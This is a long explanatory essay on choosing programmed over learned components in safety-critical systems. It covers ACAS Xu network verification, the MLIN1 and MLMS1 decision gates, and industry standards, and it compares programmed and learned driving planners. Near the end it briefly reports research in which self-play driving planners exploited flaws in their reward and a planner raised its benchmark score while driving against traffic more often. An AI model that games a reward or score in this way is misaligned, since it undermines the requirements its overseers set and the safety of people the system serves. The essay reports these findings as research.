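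The tables are also too large for current aircraft computers, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), which proposes replacing them with neural networks. A widely studied version has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) reports that using networks reduces the storage needed from 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes.

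Because the specification is complete, engineers can check whether the networks follow it without reading them. Boniol and colleagues ran five of the networks on situations from the tables and compared the answers. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of cases requiring no action, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of cases requiring a turn. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, because most situations require no action.

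The 2018 paper reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated flights. The two results may be compatible, since a weak left turn can avoid a collision as well as a strong one. The comparison by Boniol and colleagues may also be somewhat unfair to the networks. Their tables have ten values for the time until the aircraft are at the same height, but the networks have nine, so the networks may have learned from a different version. Even so, a manufacturer would be wrong to claim that these networks implement these tables.

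In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed one remedy, a hybrid that keeps the table wherever the network is unreliable. Boniol and colleagues point out that the stored pieces of table use up some of the memory saved and complicate the system. They instead compress the tables without errors, using a binary decision diagram, which represents a table as a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and merges branches that lead to the same answers. One table shrank to a diagram of 483,638 nodes that gives exactly the same advice at every grid point. No reviewer could read that many nodes, but this hardly matters because a computer can check the diagram against the entire table.

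### What a proof about a network shows

Between the grid points, there are infinitely many possible inputs, and no test can try them all. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a property for every input in a range. The two-channel Network A is small enough to show how. Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1 while both channels are between 0 and 1, and let *s* be the sum of the channels:

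- If *s* is at most 1, then h2 = 0 and the output is *s*, which is at most 1.
- If *s* is more than 1, the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, which is less than 1.

Two cases cover every input, and the proof does not require knowing what h1 and h2 are for. Another property is that equal channels must give an output of 0. Network B satisfies it because both differences are then zero. For Network A, a verifier would return a counterexample such as 0.5 and 0.5, revealing the flaw that all four original tests missed, provided somebody had thought to specify that property.

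Every neuron that replaces negative sums with zero can double the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 such neurons, could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a verifier that avoids examining most of these cases, and tried it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. It proved, for example, that within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed, the networks it checked do not advise doing nothing when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

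Verifiers have since become much faster. The 2025 competition set 186 checks on the same networks, each limited to 116 seconds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 checks across the 16 main test problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It calculates bounds on what each layer can output and divides the inputs into smaller ranges when those bounds are too loose. The competition also included much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million weights, though its inclusion does not mean that any tool could verify it.

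For networks that process pictures, the properties are much weaker than those for ACAS Xu. Most require only that the answer stay the same when a particular picture changes slightly. In one problem, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, each colour value in a small picture may change by 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the second problem, made the networks shallower and narrower because networks of this type are difficult to verify. Such a proof can rule out some erratic behaviour near a known picture, but it doesn't show whether the network will detect a pedestrian in a new one. The tools have improved greatly, but the grounding problem still limits what they can be used to prove.

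The proofs also need checking. The organisers recorded two results from the verifier CORA and five from another, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the hardware rounded numbers differently, so an assessor would want to know which computer the aircraft uses.

Even a correct proof about a network's output may not show that the aircraft is safe. The property about an approaching intruder concerns a single decision, but ACAS Xu makes a new one every second while both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole flights. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards second by second, using the networks to find which earlier situations would have led to it. If they reached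 a situation where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, they had found a dangerous flight.

They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, but still found flights in which the original networks allowed a collision. When they restricted the speed of the drone and rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, they could prove the system safe under the same assumptions. This strong result for an unreadable component was possible because engineers can define a collision between two aircraft exactly, using the same distances and speeds that the networks receive.

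### Does an open environment affect conventional software as well?

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has said that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, reply that the open environment in which a self-driving car operates is also a cause. Developers cannot foresee every situation in that environment, and this affects the safety argument however they implement the software.

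They give the example of a car passing a row of parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. If the specification never mentions hidden areas, the car may be going too fast to stop. A programmed planner and a trained one would both have this fault.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that ISO 21448, the companion to ISO 26262, already covers "insufficiency of specification" because public roads are so complex. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) studies a planner that chooses its path by conventional optimisation. Its examples of insufficient specification in driving functions include an incomplete rule for the distance to the car in front and the omission of unusual motorway signs.

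Nolte and colleagues are right that replacing a network with a program does not complete the specification, but the two differ in how engineers can fix a gap once they notice it. In a programmed planner, an engineer can add a rule that reuses the stopping-distance formula. If a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead, the car must satisfy *v* × 0.5 + *v*² ÷ 16 ≤ 10, which limits it to about 9.3 m/s (33 km/h) on a dry road. A reviewer can read the rule, and a tester can check it at the boundary. For a trained planner, Nolte and colleagues suggest adding labelled hidden areas to the training data. The developers would then have to measure whether the network had learned to slow down and whether it had got worse at anything else.

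Readable code also makes the gap easier to notice. Someone who reads a programmed planner can see that no line deals with hidden areas, but a network that has never learned about them looks no different from one that has. Readable units are therefore more useful in an open environment, where the specification will keep turning out to be incomplete. Nolte and colleagues themselves accept that trained models' opacity and sensitivity to small input changes are problems specific to AI.

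### Are large programs readable?

A sceptic could object that conventional software is readable only in small examples. A modern car runs far more code than one person could read, and a fault may arise from how many units interact, even if each looks correct. Nolte and colleagues list such complexity as a source of uncertainty separate from a network's opacity.

The objection is a fair warning against trusting code review too much. But assessors don't have to read a whole program at once. The standard's rules on size and cohesion let them review it in pieces, and a traceability record shows which pieces matter for a given hazard. A program too tangled to review this way would also break those rules, which is a reason to reject it but doesn't justify accepting a network.

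The ACAS Xu tables are a harder case because they are generated software. They are conventional in that a program calculated them from a model people designed, but nobody has read all 450 million entries. Reviewers can instead read the much smaller model, which describes how encounters develop and the penalty for each outcome. If they find a wrong table entry, they can change it without affecting any other situation, whereas changing a weight in one of the networks may affect its advice in millions of situations.

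## When is conventional software the better choice?

Because corrections to a network are hard to contain, it seems fair to expect developers to justify a network before they build one. Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report makes this a requirement, MLIN1, which it adds to the software part of ISO 26262. They describe MLIN1 as a "decision gate" that a project has to pass before it develops an ML component.

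### The decision gate

Under MLIN1, developers must first assess, for each safety requirement, whether it needs an ML component or whether a programmed component can "acceptably" implement it. If a programmed component can, "programming shall be used rather than ML". In a standard, "shall" marks an obligation, so MLIN1 is stricter than the 2017 paper, in which Salay and colleagues wrote only that conventional programming "can be required" for functions that engineers can specify fully.

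Salay and Czarnecki give three reasons for the gate: ML components are immature, their specifications are missing, and their models are unreadable. The first reason may eventually stop applying. Verification tools, for instance, are much faster than they were in 2018. The missing specifications and unreadable models have proved harder to overcome.

Conventional software is the better choice mainly when engineers can write a complete specification. Salay and Czarnecki say that programming is then possible and that developers should choose it. This makes sense because developers train a network on examples when they cannot write the rule. If they can write it, they learn nothing new about the right answers from the examples, and the network adds an error rate and weights that nobody can read. The network may still be smaller or faster than the program, as the ACAS Xu networks were, but MLIN1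 doesn't mention such advantages.

The gate applies only to safety requirements. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a detector that draws a box around each object and names it. If only the box matters for safety, the naming function does not need the same rigour, and developers can train a network for it without passing the gate.

Developers make the assessment at the start of software development, before they write the detailed software requirements, and return to it later. Salay and Czarnecki list questions for teams investigating a failure, starting with whether a programmed implementation could address it. A team may have had good reasons to train a network and then discover that most of its failures come from one situation that a short rule would cover.

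### Making a requirement specifiable

Many requirements fail the test as first written, and Salay and Czarnecki suggest two ways to fix them. Their example starts with the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters". Engineers cannot specify this completely because nobody knows the full set of conditions that make something a pedestrian. According to Salay and Czarnecki, engineers can precisely state the requirement "detect obstacles within 10 meters" and program it using signal processing and either radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

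If the architects have given both requirements to the same component, developers can split it, programming the obstacle part and training a network only for the pedestrian part. This helps as long as the programmed part does not depend on the network. The function `brake_decision` is readable, but if a camera network supplies its distances, a wrong distance still produces a wrong decision.

The other option is to replace the requirement with a stricter one that engineers can specify. The original requirement is that the software must report every pedestrian within 10 metres, and the stricter one is that it must report every obstacle within that distance. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so software that meets the stricter requirement also meets the original. The engineers no longer have to define a pedestrian, but their definition of an obstacle must include every pedestrian. If they count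 only objects taller than 50 centimetres, for example, the software may ignore somebody lying in the road.

The stricter requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid pedestrians. With the braking figures assumed for `brake_decision`, such a car could stop within 10 metres from speeds of up to about 33 km/h. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that the requirement is not enough if the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to choose. An obstacle detector would give the same output for a person and a litter bin, so the planner would have no basis for choosing to hit the bin. That choice requires P itself, and so probably an ML component. A maker could instead have the car brake in its lane whatever is ahead, and the obstacle detector would then be sufficient.

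Changing the surroundings can have the same effect as changing the requirement. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, note that existing driverless metros operate in a protected environment. Where fences and platform doors keep people off the track, there is much less need for software to recognise them. Factories use light barriers, which stop a machine when anything interrupts a beam, whether a hand or a cardboard box. The barrier therefore implements a strengthened requirement in hardware. According to TR 5469, the standard IEC 61496 defines the detection of a person in measurable terms, requiring a certain number of measurement samples to return a value within a stated tolerance.

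TR 5469 describes another route, in which engineers train a model, analyse its learned parameters to extract knowledge, and put that knowledge into a conventional design, to which existing standards apply. Suppose a team trains a model on thousands of test stops and finds that cars on wet roads slow down at about 5 metres per second squared. The programmers can write that value into `brake_decision`, where a reviewer can see and question it. This works only if the knowledge fits into a few numbers or rules.

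### If the function has to be learned

A second requirement, MLMS1, applies when developers cannot avoid machine learning. They must choose the type of model that "maximizes interpretability relative to the expressiveness required to correctly implement the function". Expressiveness is the range of functions that a type of model can represent. A straight line, for instance, cannot represent a curve, however much data the developers have. If they use a model that is harder to read than the function requires, they must justify this in the safety case.

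The emergency stop button with two redundant channels shows what this means. (A programmer could write the function in one line, so it would never pass the first gate, but it is small enough to check.) The output must be 1 when the channels x1 and x2 disagree and 0 when they agree. The simplest candidate is a single weighted sum with a threshold:

output 1 if a × x1 + b × x2 > c, otherwise output 0

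The four on/off cases require the following:

- Both off: the sum is 0, so c must be at least 0.
- Only x1 on: a must be greater than c.
- Only x2 on: b must be greater than c.
- Both on: a + b must be no greater than c.

The second and third conditions make a + b greater than 2c, which is at least c because c is not negative. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of numbers works and the model is not expressive enough. A two-level decision tree is expressive enough. It first checks whether channel 1 is on. If channel 1 is on, the tree outputs 1 when channel 2 is off, and if channel 1 is off, it outputs 1 when channel 2 is on. Under MLMS1, a developer would therefore choose the tree, and would have to justify using network A instead, because network A's two neurons do not match the parts of the requirement.

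For larger tasks, Salay and Czarnecki mention Bayesian networks as an example of a readable model type, since their parts stand for named quantities such as temperature. They warn that decision trees and linear formulas become harder to read as inputs are added, or if the inputs have no intuitive meaning. Another requirement, MLMS2, favours models with a partial specification built in. For example, convolutional image networks respond to a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. If the two requirements conflict, MLMS1, which covers readability, takes priority over MLMS2.

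MLMS1 is harder to apply to a pedestrian detector. To apply the words "correctly implement", developers must be able to recognise a correct implementation, but without a complete specification they have only a test score. Suppose a readable model finds 97 per cent of the pedestrians in the test pictures and a deep network finds 98 per cent. A developer could claim that the extra percentage point shows a need for more expressiveness, and MLMS1 provides no way to decide how many more missed pedestrians would be acceptable in exchange for readability.

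### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) goes further than MLMS1 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that developers should design models that are interpretable from the start. Many researchers hope to make black boxes (models whose calculations people cannot follow) acceptable by adding explanations afterwards. Rudin argues that this is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause serious harm, using examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

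*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) advises against black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary" and questions whether they ever are. It adds that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as online advertising, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. If so, readable alternatives are lacking partly because few people have looked for them. Under MLMS1, a developer would have to look for a readable alternative.

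The warning about explanations is well founded, since researchers have found many explanations that fit the examples they came from but fail on new data. The claim that black boxes are never necessary is more doubtful. TR 5469 points out that even decision trees quickly reach "a complexity that defies understanding" in real applications. A tree with five yes-or-no questions before each answer has at most 32 paths, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon. With 20 questions, it can have more than a million. TR 5469 suggests tools that produce smaller trees, such as optimal classification trees, but a small tree may not be accurate enough.

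The two sides also tend to have different inputs in mind. A model that predicts a patient's risk may receive age, blood pressure and a list of diagnoses, which a readable rule can use directly because they already mean something to a doctor. A pedestrian detector receives pixels, and a rule about the brightness of individual pixels would be hard to understand even if it were short. Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for components whose inputs are measured or named quantities, including many controllers and planners. Interpretable models for camera images are still a research topic, though Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where they could replace black boxes.

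Being readable is also not enough for a model to pass MLIN1. The model still learned its behaviour from examples, and engineers should have programmed that behaviour if they could have specified it completely.

### Rules in other industries

Salay and Czarnecki wrote for car makers, but IEC 61508, the general standard for industry, has favoured conventional software for much longer. Its table of techniques for designing software architecture includes "Artificial intelligence - fault correction". The 1997 IEC draft makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. From SIL 2 to SIL 4, it rates the technique NR, or "positively not recommended for this safety integrity level".

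Under the draft by IEC, a developer who uses a technique rated NR should give the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. This requirement is much like MLIN1, except that the developer also has to persuade the assessor. Even so, people often read the rating as a ban. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, find the same rating in the 2010 edition and conclude that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

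The row also covers less than people often assume. It concerns the use of AI to correct faults in a running system, and it predates the training of deep networks to recognise pedestrians. *AI at work* (2021) observes that IEC 61508 does not yet consider learning systems. It also found that another part of the standard mentions AI as a very efficient way to predict and control faults, which is hard to reconcile with the rating.

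The reasons for the rating matter more, because they apply to trained components in general. According to Sovrano and Masetti, the concern is that AI may make it harder to achieve these properties:

- correctness with respect to the software safety requirements
- freedom from design faults
- simplicity and understandability
- predictable behaviour
- a design that people can verify and test

Sovrano and Masetti report that standards for nuclear plants (IEC 60880) and aircraft (DO-178C) ban AI at high integrity levels, and that the railway standard EN 50128 is as rigid as IEC 61508. They consider ISO 26262 the only safety standard that allows AI, because it doesn't mention AI. This is a generous interpretation, and Rudolph and colleagues had earlier interpreted the automotive standards the opposite way. TR 5469 confirms that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, but doesn't name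 them.

IEC is revising its standard, and TR 5469 describes the AI row as under review. In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), for a vote. The new Part 1 will clarify how its scope covers AI, which IEC categorizes as a class of software technology. The third edition was still in development in November 2026, when voting closed on the new Part 5. Sovrano and Masetti had expected the standard to be revised or replaced by 2024.

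In April 2026, the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to the current railway software standard, EN 50716, *Railway Applications*. The draft adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements, and leaves the existing recommendations unchanged. CENELEC explains that mature standards for verifying AI systems do not exist yet. The draft also describes the problem of the missing software unit. When software learns its behaviour from training data, developers do not break the system requirements down into parts they can trace to particular components.

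The same draft is less restrictive about AI used during development. Its table of recommended techniques is meant for functions that run in the finished railway system and does not apply directly to support tools or the production of source code. A railway company could have a language model write a function like `brake_decision`, provided that people check the result as the standard requires. The function would still be conventional software, because reviewers could read every line. As models get better at writing programs, programmed components should become easier to produce, which would make a rule like MLIN1 easier to follow.

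Government agencies have raised similar concerns about operational technology, the systems that control physical processes such as water treatment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, lists the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions as a risk to functional safety. That difficulty makes it "challenging to diagnose and correct errors or properly audit a system". The guidance also warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate and that adding AI usually makes the system more complex. It recommends that operators assess the business case for each use of AI, but doesn't tell them to prefer conventional software. This is a weaker test than MLIN1, because a network can be profitable even when it isn't necessary.

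Not everyone supports a general preference for conventional software. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that fixed rules tied to integrity levels hardly suit machine learning, and that excluding it holds back safety concepts for mobile robots. It proposes that developers argue each case individually. Sovrano and Masetti add that the restrictions have drawbacks outside safety. For example, AI could save energy by deciding when to switch on the heaters that keep railway points free of ice. Both objections apply more to a ban than to a rule that allows a network if nothing else will do the job.

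### Conditions that favour conventional software

Taken together, these rules and arguments suggest the following conditions:

| Condition | Why it favours conventional software |
|---|---|
| Engineers can state the right output for every permitted input | Training examples add nothing to what the engineers already know |
| Engineers can specify a stricter requirement, and the product remains useful and safe under it | The software no longer has to recognise something that nobody can define |
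| The inputs are measured quantities, such as speed or pressure | Engineers can write rules about them directly, which they cannot do for pixels |
| Engineers understand the physics involved | A known scientific relationship can provide a transparent and sufficiently complete model |
| The operator can control the surroundings | Barriers and fences keep out the situations that are hardest to specify |
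| Dangerous situations are rare | Developers may never collect enough examples, but a rule also covers cases that nobody has recorded |
| The required integrity level is high | Thomas and Conrad expect a single ML component to reach only the lower levels |
| The process will change, or staff must trace faults quickly | Models can lose accuracy when conditions change, and their errors are hard to diagnose |

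The first two conditions decide the outcome under MLIN1. The others make those two more likely to hold, or make a wrong choice more serious. A high integrity level is not enough by itself to favor conventional software. Emergency braking for pedestrians, for example, belongs at the highest level, but that does not make it easier to specify what a pedestrian looks like.

### Weak points of the gate

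Strengthening a requirement can make a product worse and sometimes less safe. A car that brakes for every obstacle will also brake for a plastic bag, and the driver behind may not expect it. Let W be the set of objects worth braking for. The original requirement is that D contain all of P, but to avoid needless braking, D must also lie inside W. Reporting exactly the obstacles works only if O contains every pedestrian and nothing the car should drive over. If engineers widen O to make sure it includes every pedestrian, it will also include more plastic bags.

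Thomas and Conrad show that this affects safety as well as comfort. Their typical safety goals for driverless trains include recognising dangerous objects and people near the track, and avoiding unjustified emergency braking, which can throw standing passengers to the floor. A requirement that looks stricter, and so safer, for one hazard may violate the safety goal for another.

Salay and Czarnecki anticipate part of this problem. They allow strengthening a requirement only if the stricter version "still provides acceptable functionality". For example, a self-driving car should plan more carefully around pedestrians because their movements are hard to predict. A programmer could treat everything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian, but Salay and Czarnecki call it unrealistic to do this for all objects. They would use the rule only when a trained detector is unsure.

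The gate also depends on how well the sensors work. Engineers can specify completely what the software must do with a set of lidar measurements, but whether those measurements reveal an obstacle is a question about the world. Suppose a lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart, and the program reports an obstacle if at least five neighbouring beams in one sweep return from the same distance. The gap between beams grows with distance:

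| Distance | What needs this range | Gap between beams | Beams that hit a person 40 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Car at 33 km/h | 3.5 cm | About 11 |
| 35 m | Car at 72 km/h | 12 cm | About 3 |
| 990 m | Train at 160 km/h, braking at 1 m/s² | 3.5 m | 1 or none |

The rule detects the person at 10 metres but not at 35. Lowering the threshold from five beams to three would help, but raindrops and exhaust fumes would then trigger more false alarms. This sensor is useless at the distance a train needs. This may be why Thomas and Conrad class obstacle detection on railways as difficult to formalise and suited to machine learning, while Salay and Czarnecki use obstacle detection as their example of a function that engineers can program. Both can be right, because Salay and Czarnecki describe a car looking 10 metres ahead, and a train may need to look a hundred times as far.

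A reviewer can see the number five in the programmed detector's code, calculate the distance at which the detector stops finding people, and limit the vehicle's speed accordingly. This is an advantage over a network with the same blind spot, which has no readable value from which to calculate that distance.

The most serious weakness is that Salay and Czarnecki do not define "acceptably". It could mean that the program meets the safety requirement, that customers will tolerate the result, or that the program is at least as safe as a network would be. Suppose a programmed obstacle detector misses 2 objects in 10,000, a network misses 1, and the safety requirement permits 3. Developers must then use the program under the first meaning but the network under the third, and they can learn that the network is safer only by building and measuring both.

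The first reading fits the rest of the report best, since Salay and Czarnecki want developers to program whatever they can specify completely. But it could require a maker to choose the component that misses more objects, a drawback they do not discuss. They might reply that the measured rates are uncertain, and that a reviewer can find and correct the program's errors more easily. Choosing the program for those reasons is reasonable when the difference is small, but hard to defend if the program misses ten times as many objects.

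The assessment also leaves out the resources a programmed component needs. Because the ACAS Xu tables need so much memory, a maker could have argued in 2018 that no programmed component was acceptable. That argument became much weaker once Boniol and colleagues had compressed a table. The outcome can therefore change as conventional programming improves, which is a reason to repeat the assessment and to record why the developers rejected a programmed version.

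### Applying the gate to three functions

An infusion pump must never exceed the maximum dose rate that the hospital has set for each drug. The dose rate is the flow multiplied by the concentration and divided by the patient's weight. At 10 millilitres per hour, 2 milligrams per millilitre and 80 kilograms, it is 0.25 milligrams per kilogram per hour. If the limit is 0.3, the pump may run. If a nurse types 100 instead of 10, the rate is 2.5 and the pump must not run. Because the formula is known and every combination of inputs has one right answer, developers must write this check as conventional software. A model trained on past prescriptions might detect an unusual dose below the limit, which could be a useful extra warning, but developers must not use it to enforce the limit.

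The warehouse robot in TR 5469 uses a network to turn camera images into distances, so that it can stop before it hits anything. The requirement says nothing about what the robot might hit, so it is already an obstacle requirement, and a lidar can measure the distances without any training. At 2 metres per second, with half a second of delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. The beams of the lidar described above are only 7 millimetres apart at that range. Under MLIN1, the maker should use the lidar and a program unless there is a good reason against them. There might be one. A lidar that scans a single plane at ankle height will miss a pallet sticking out from a shelf, which a camera could see. The maker could add more scanners, and at that point the decision turns on their price, about which MLIN1 gives no guidance. (TR 5469 uses the robot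 to show how to analyse such a system, not to recommend the design.)

The third function predicts whether a person standing at the kerb will step into the road. Drivers judge this from posture, gaze and experience, and engineers have only examples of correct predictions. They could strengthen the requirement by assuming that everybody will step out, but the car would drive very slowly along every busy street. Machine learning is therefore acceptable here. The developers should still separate out the stopping-distance calculation and program it. Under MLMS1, they should also try a readable model first, such as a small decision tree that receives each person's position, speed and direction of gaze from other components. If a neural network predicts much better, they can use it and explain the choice in the safety case. If failures later cluster around bus stops, where people hurry across to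 catch a bus, a programmer can add a lower speed limit near every bus stop on the map.

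## How do programmed and learned versions of the same function compare?

Under the decision gate, a team may have to choose a program over a network without knowing which would cause fewer accidents. Motion planning for cars gives some idea of the consequences, because researchers have put programmed and learned planners through the same tests. A motion planner uses information about the car's surroundings to choose the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. The ACAS Xu networks copied a table, so their errors could be counted by comparing their outputs with it. No such table exists for driving in traffic, so researchers compare planners by how well they drive, mostly in simulation.

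### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the simulator replays a recorded drive without letting the planner control the car. The planner proposes a path at each moment, and the score depends on how far that path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, so an error at one moment changes the situation at the next. If a planner always steers slightly too far to the right, its error stays small in an open-loop test because the simulator keeps putting the car back on the human driver's path, but in a closed-loop test the car may drift off the road.

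The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, includes both kinds of test. Its closed-loop scenarios last 15 seconds. The score for each scenario runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, comfort, compliance with speed limits and the time left before a possible collision. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces it to zero. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements (non-reactive traffic) or respond to the car (reactive traffic).

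### The result from 2023

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran both kinds of planner on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, a selection called Val14. Their simplest programmed planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = *a* × (1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)^δ − (*s*\* ÷ *s*)²)

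Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the gap it should keep. Engineers choose the acceleration limit *a* and the exponent δ. With *a* = 1 metre per second squared, δ = 4, *v*₀ = 15 metres per second and *s*\* = 20 metres, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a 40-metre gap accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. With a 20-metre gap it brakes at 0.2, and with a 10-metre gap it brakes at 3.2. A reviewer can question each of these numbers, just as they can question the 8 in `brake_decision`.

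Dauner and colleagues extended the formula into a planner called PDM-Closed. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to produce 15 proposals, simulates each for four seconds, scores them and picks the best. If even the best proposal would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

| Planner | Type | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
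|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Programmed | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Programmed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| Replay of the human driver | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

The programmed planners did better than the learned ones in closed-loop tests but worse in open-loop tests. PDM-Open, which had the best open-loop score, receives only the centerline of its route and the car's own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. A high open-loop score is therefore very weak evidence that a planner is safe.

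The closed-loop test also favored PDM-Closed. Its programmers wrote a scoring rule that closely resembles nuPlan's own, and the simulator gave it a detailed map and exact positions for every object, which no real car has. The reactive traffic ran on IDM, the formula PDM-Closed is built on, and Dauner and colleagues call that traffic unrealistically passive. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that rule-based planners and hybrid planners, which combine a learned planner with programmed rules, scored lower when its own simulation of reactive traffic replaced IDM. PDM-Closed scored 92 even though it cannot change lanes. The replayed human driver scored only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because a recording cannot respond to cars that move differently than they did in the original drive, so the higher score doesn't mean that PDM-Closed drives better than a person.

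### Learned planners since 2023

Most of the learned planners in that study imitated recorded human driving, and newer planners trained this way still score below PDM-Closed. The learned planners that score higher use reinforcement learning, in which a training program lets the network drive in a simulator, rewards progress, penalises violations and adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Gigaflow (2025) and the planner in *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) learned by self-play, practising in traffic that includes copies of the same network.

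The table gives closed-loop scores in reactive traffic. InterPlan is a harder version of nuPlan with construction zones, crashed cars and pedestrians who step into the road.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Programmed | 92.1 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 proposals | Programmed | 92.3 | 42.0 |
| SPDM, 60 proposals | Programmed | 91.6 | 63.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned by imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
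| Gigaflow | Learned by reinforcement | 93.8 | – |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.18 | 54.1 |
| TerraZero | Learned by reinforcement | 94.19 | 70.9 |

TerraZero's lead of 0.01 points on Val14 is not meaningful, and the benchmark has little room left to separate good planners. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), who built *Mosaic* from PDM-Closed and a version of FlowDrive, examined the 16 at-fault collisions that remained in their tests. They judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, for instance because the car was already in a collision when the scenario began.

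The lead on InterPlan is larger, although the official set has only 80 scenarios. Wu and colleagues point out that SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, needs one setting to do well on Val14 and another to do well on InterPlan, whereas a single trained network leads on both. They also adjust some of the network's inputs for each benchmark, though without retraining it, which slightly weakens the contrast. Programmed planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that beats PDM-Closed by a significant margin.

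People still wrote traffic rules for TerraZero, but as training penalties instead of instructions in the car. A missing or badly designed penalty can cause a driving fault. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), planners trained by a similar method exploited flaws in the reward at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

A benchmark score can have the same kind of gap. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, studied NAVSIM, a driving benchmark whose original score gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. They made 42 pairs of paths that matched on everything the score measures, but one path in each pair went against the traffic direction, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in score was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning raised the score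 of one planner, ReCogDrive-2B, from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both, so training towards a score does not always make the unmeasured behaviour worse. But a developer who uses a score as evidence for a requirement has to check that the score measures that requirement.

Construction zones are one place where programmed rules still did better in 2026. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed such zones from dashcam videos recorded in 17 US cities and tested planners on 512 of them. With non-reactive traffic, the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 53.0 and a hybrid planner 57.5, while three learned planners scored only 17.7, 24.0 and 32.7. None of these scores is good. The learned planner that scored 24.0 collided in 52 per cent of scenes, compared with 2 per cent for PDM-Closed, which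 drove very cautiously. The learned planners had trained on ordinary nuPlan driving, and *Dash2Sim* did not test TerraZero, which had practised among simulated traffic cones and might do much better.

In 2023, a developer could defend a programmed planner by saying that it drove better than a learned one. That argument no longer holds in general. The remaining argument is that people can read and correct a programmed planner.

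### Planning from a network's view of the road

A planner in a real car gets its information from a perception network that makes mistakes. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested whether programmed planners can cope with these mistakes. Look used UniAD, a driving model with trained modules that detect objects, predict their movements and mark the road, followed by a learned planner. He kept the perception modules unchanged and replaced the planner with 16 different combinations of textbook methods. He tested each combination in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars.

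Nine of the 16 programmed planners scored higher than UniAD's own learned planner, and seven scored lower. The best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It combined a search for paths that a car can physically steer with a calculation that sets the speed and adjusts the path. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit that car 31 times and the programmed one hit it 13 times. When another car steered straight at the vehicle, the programmed planner did no better, because UniAD did not predict the turn.

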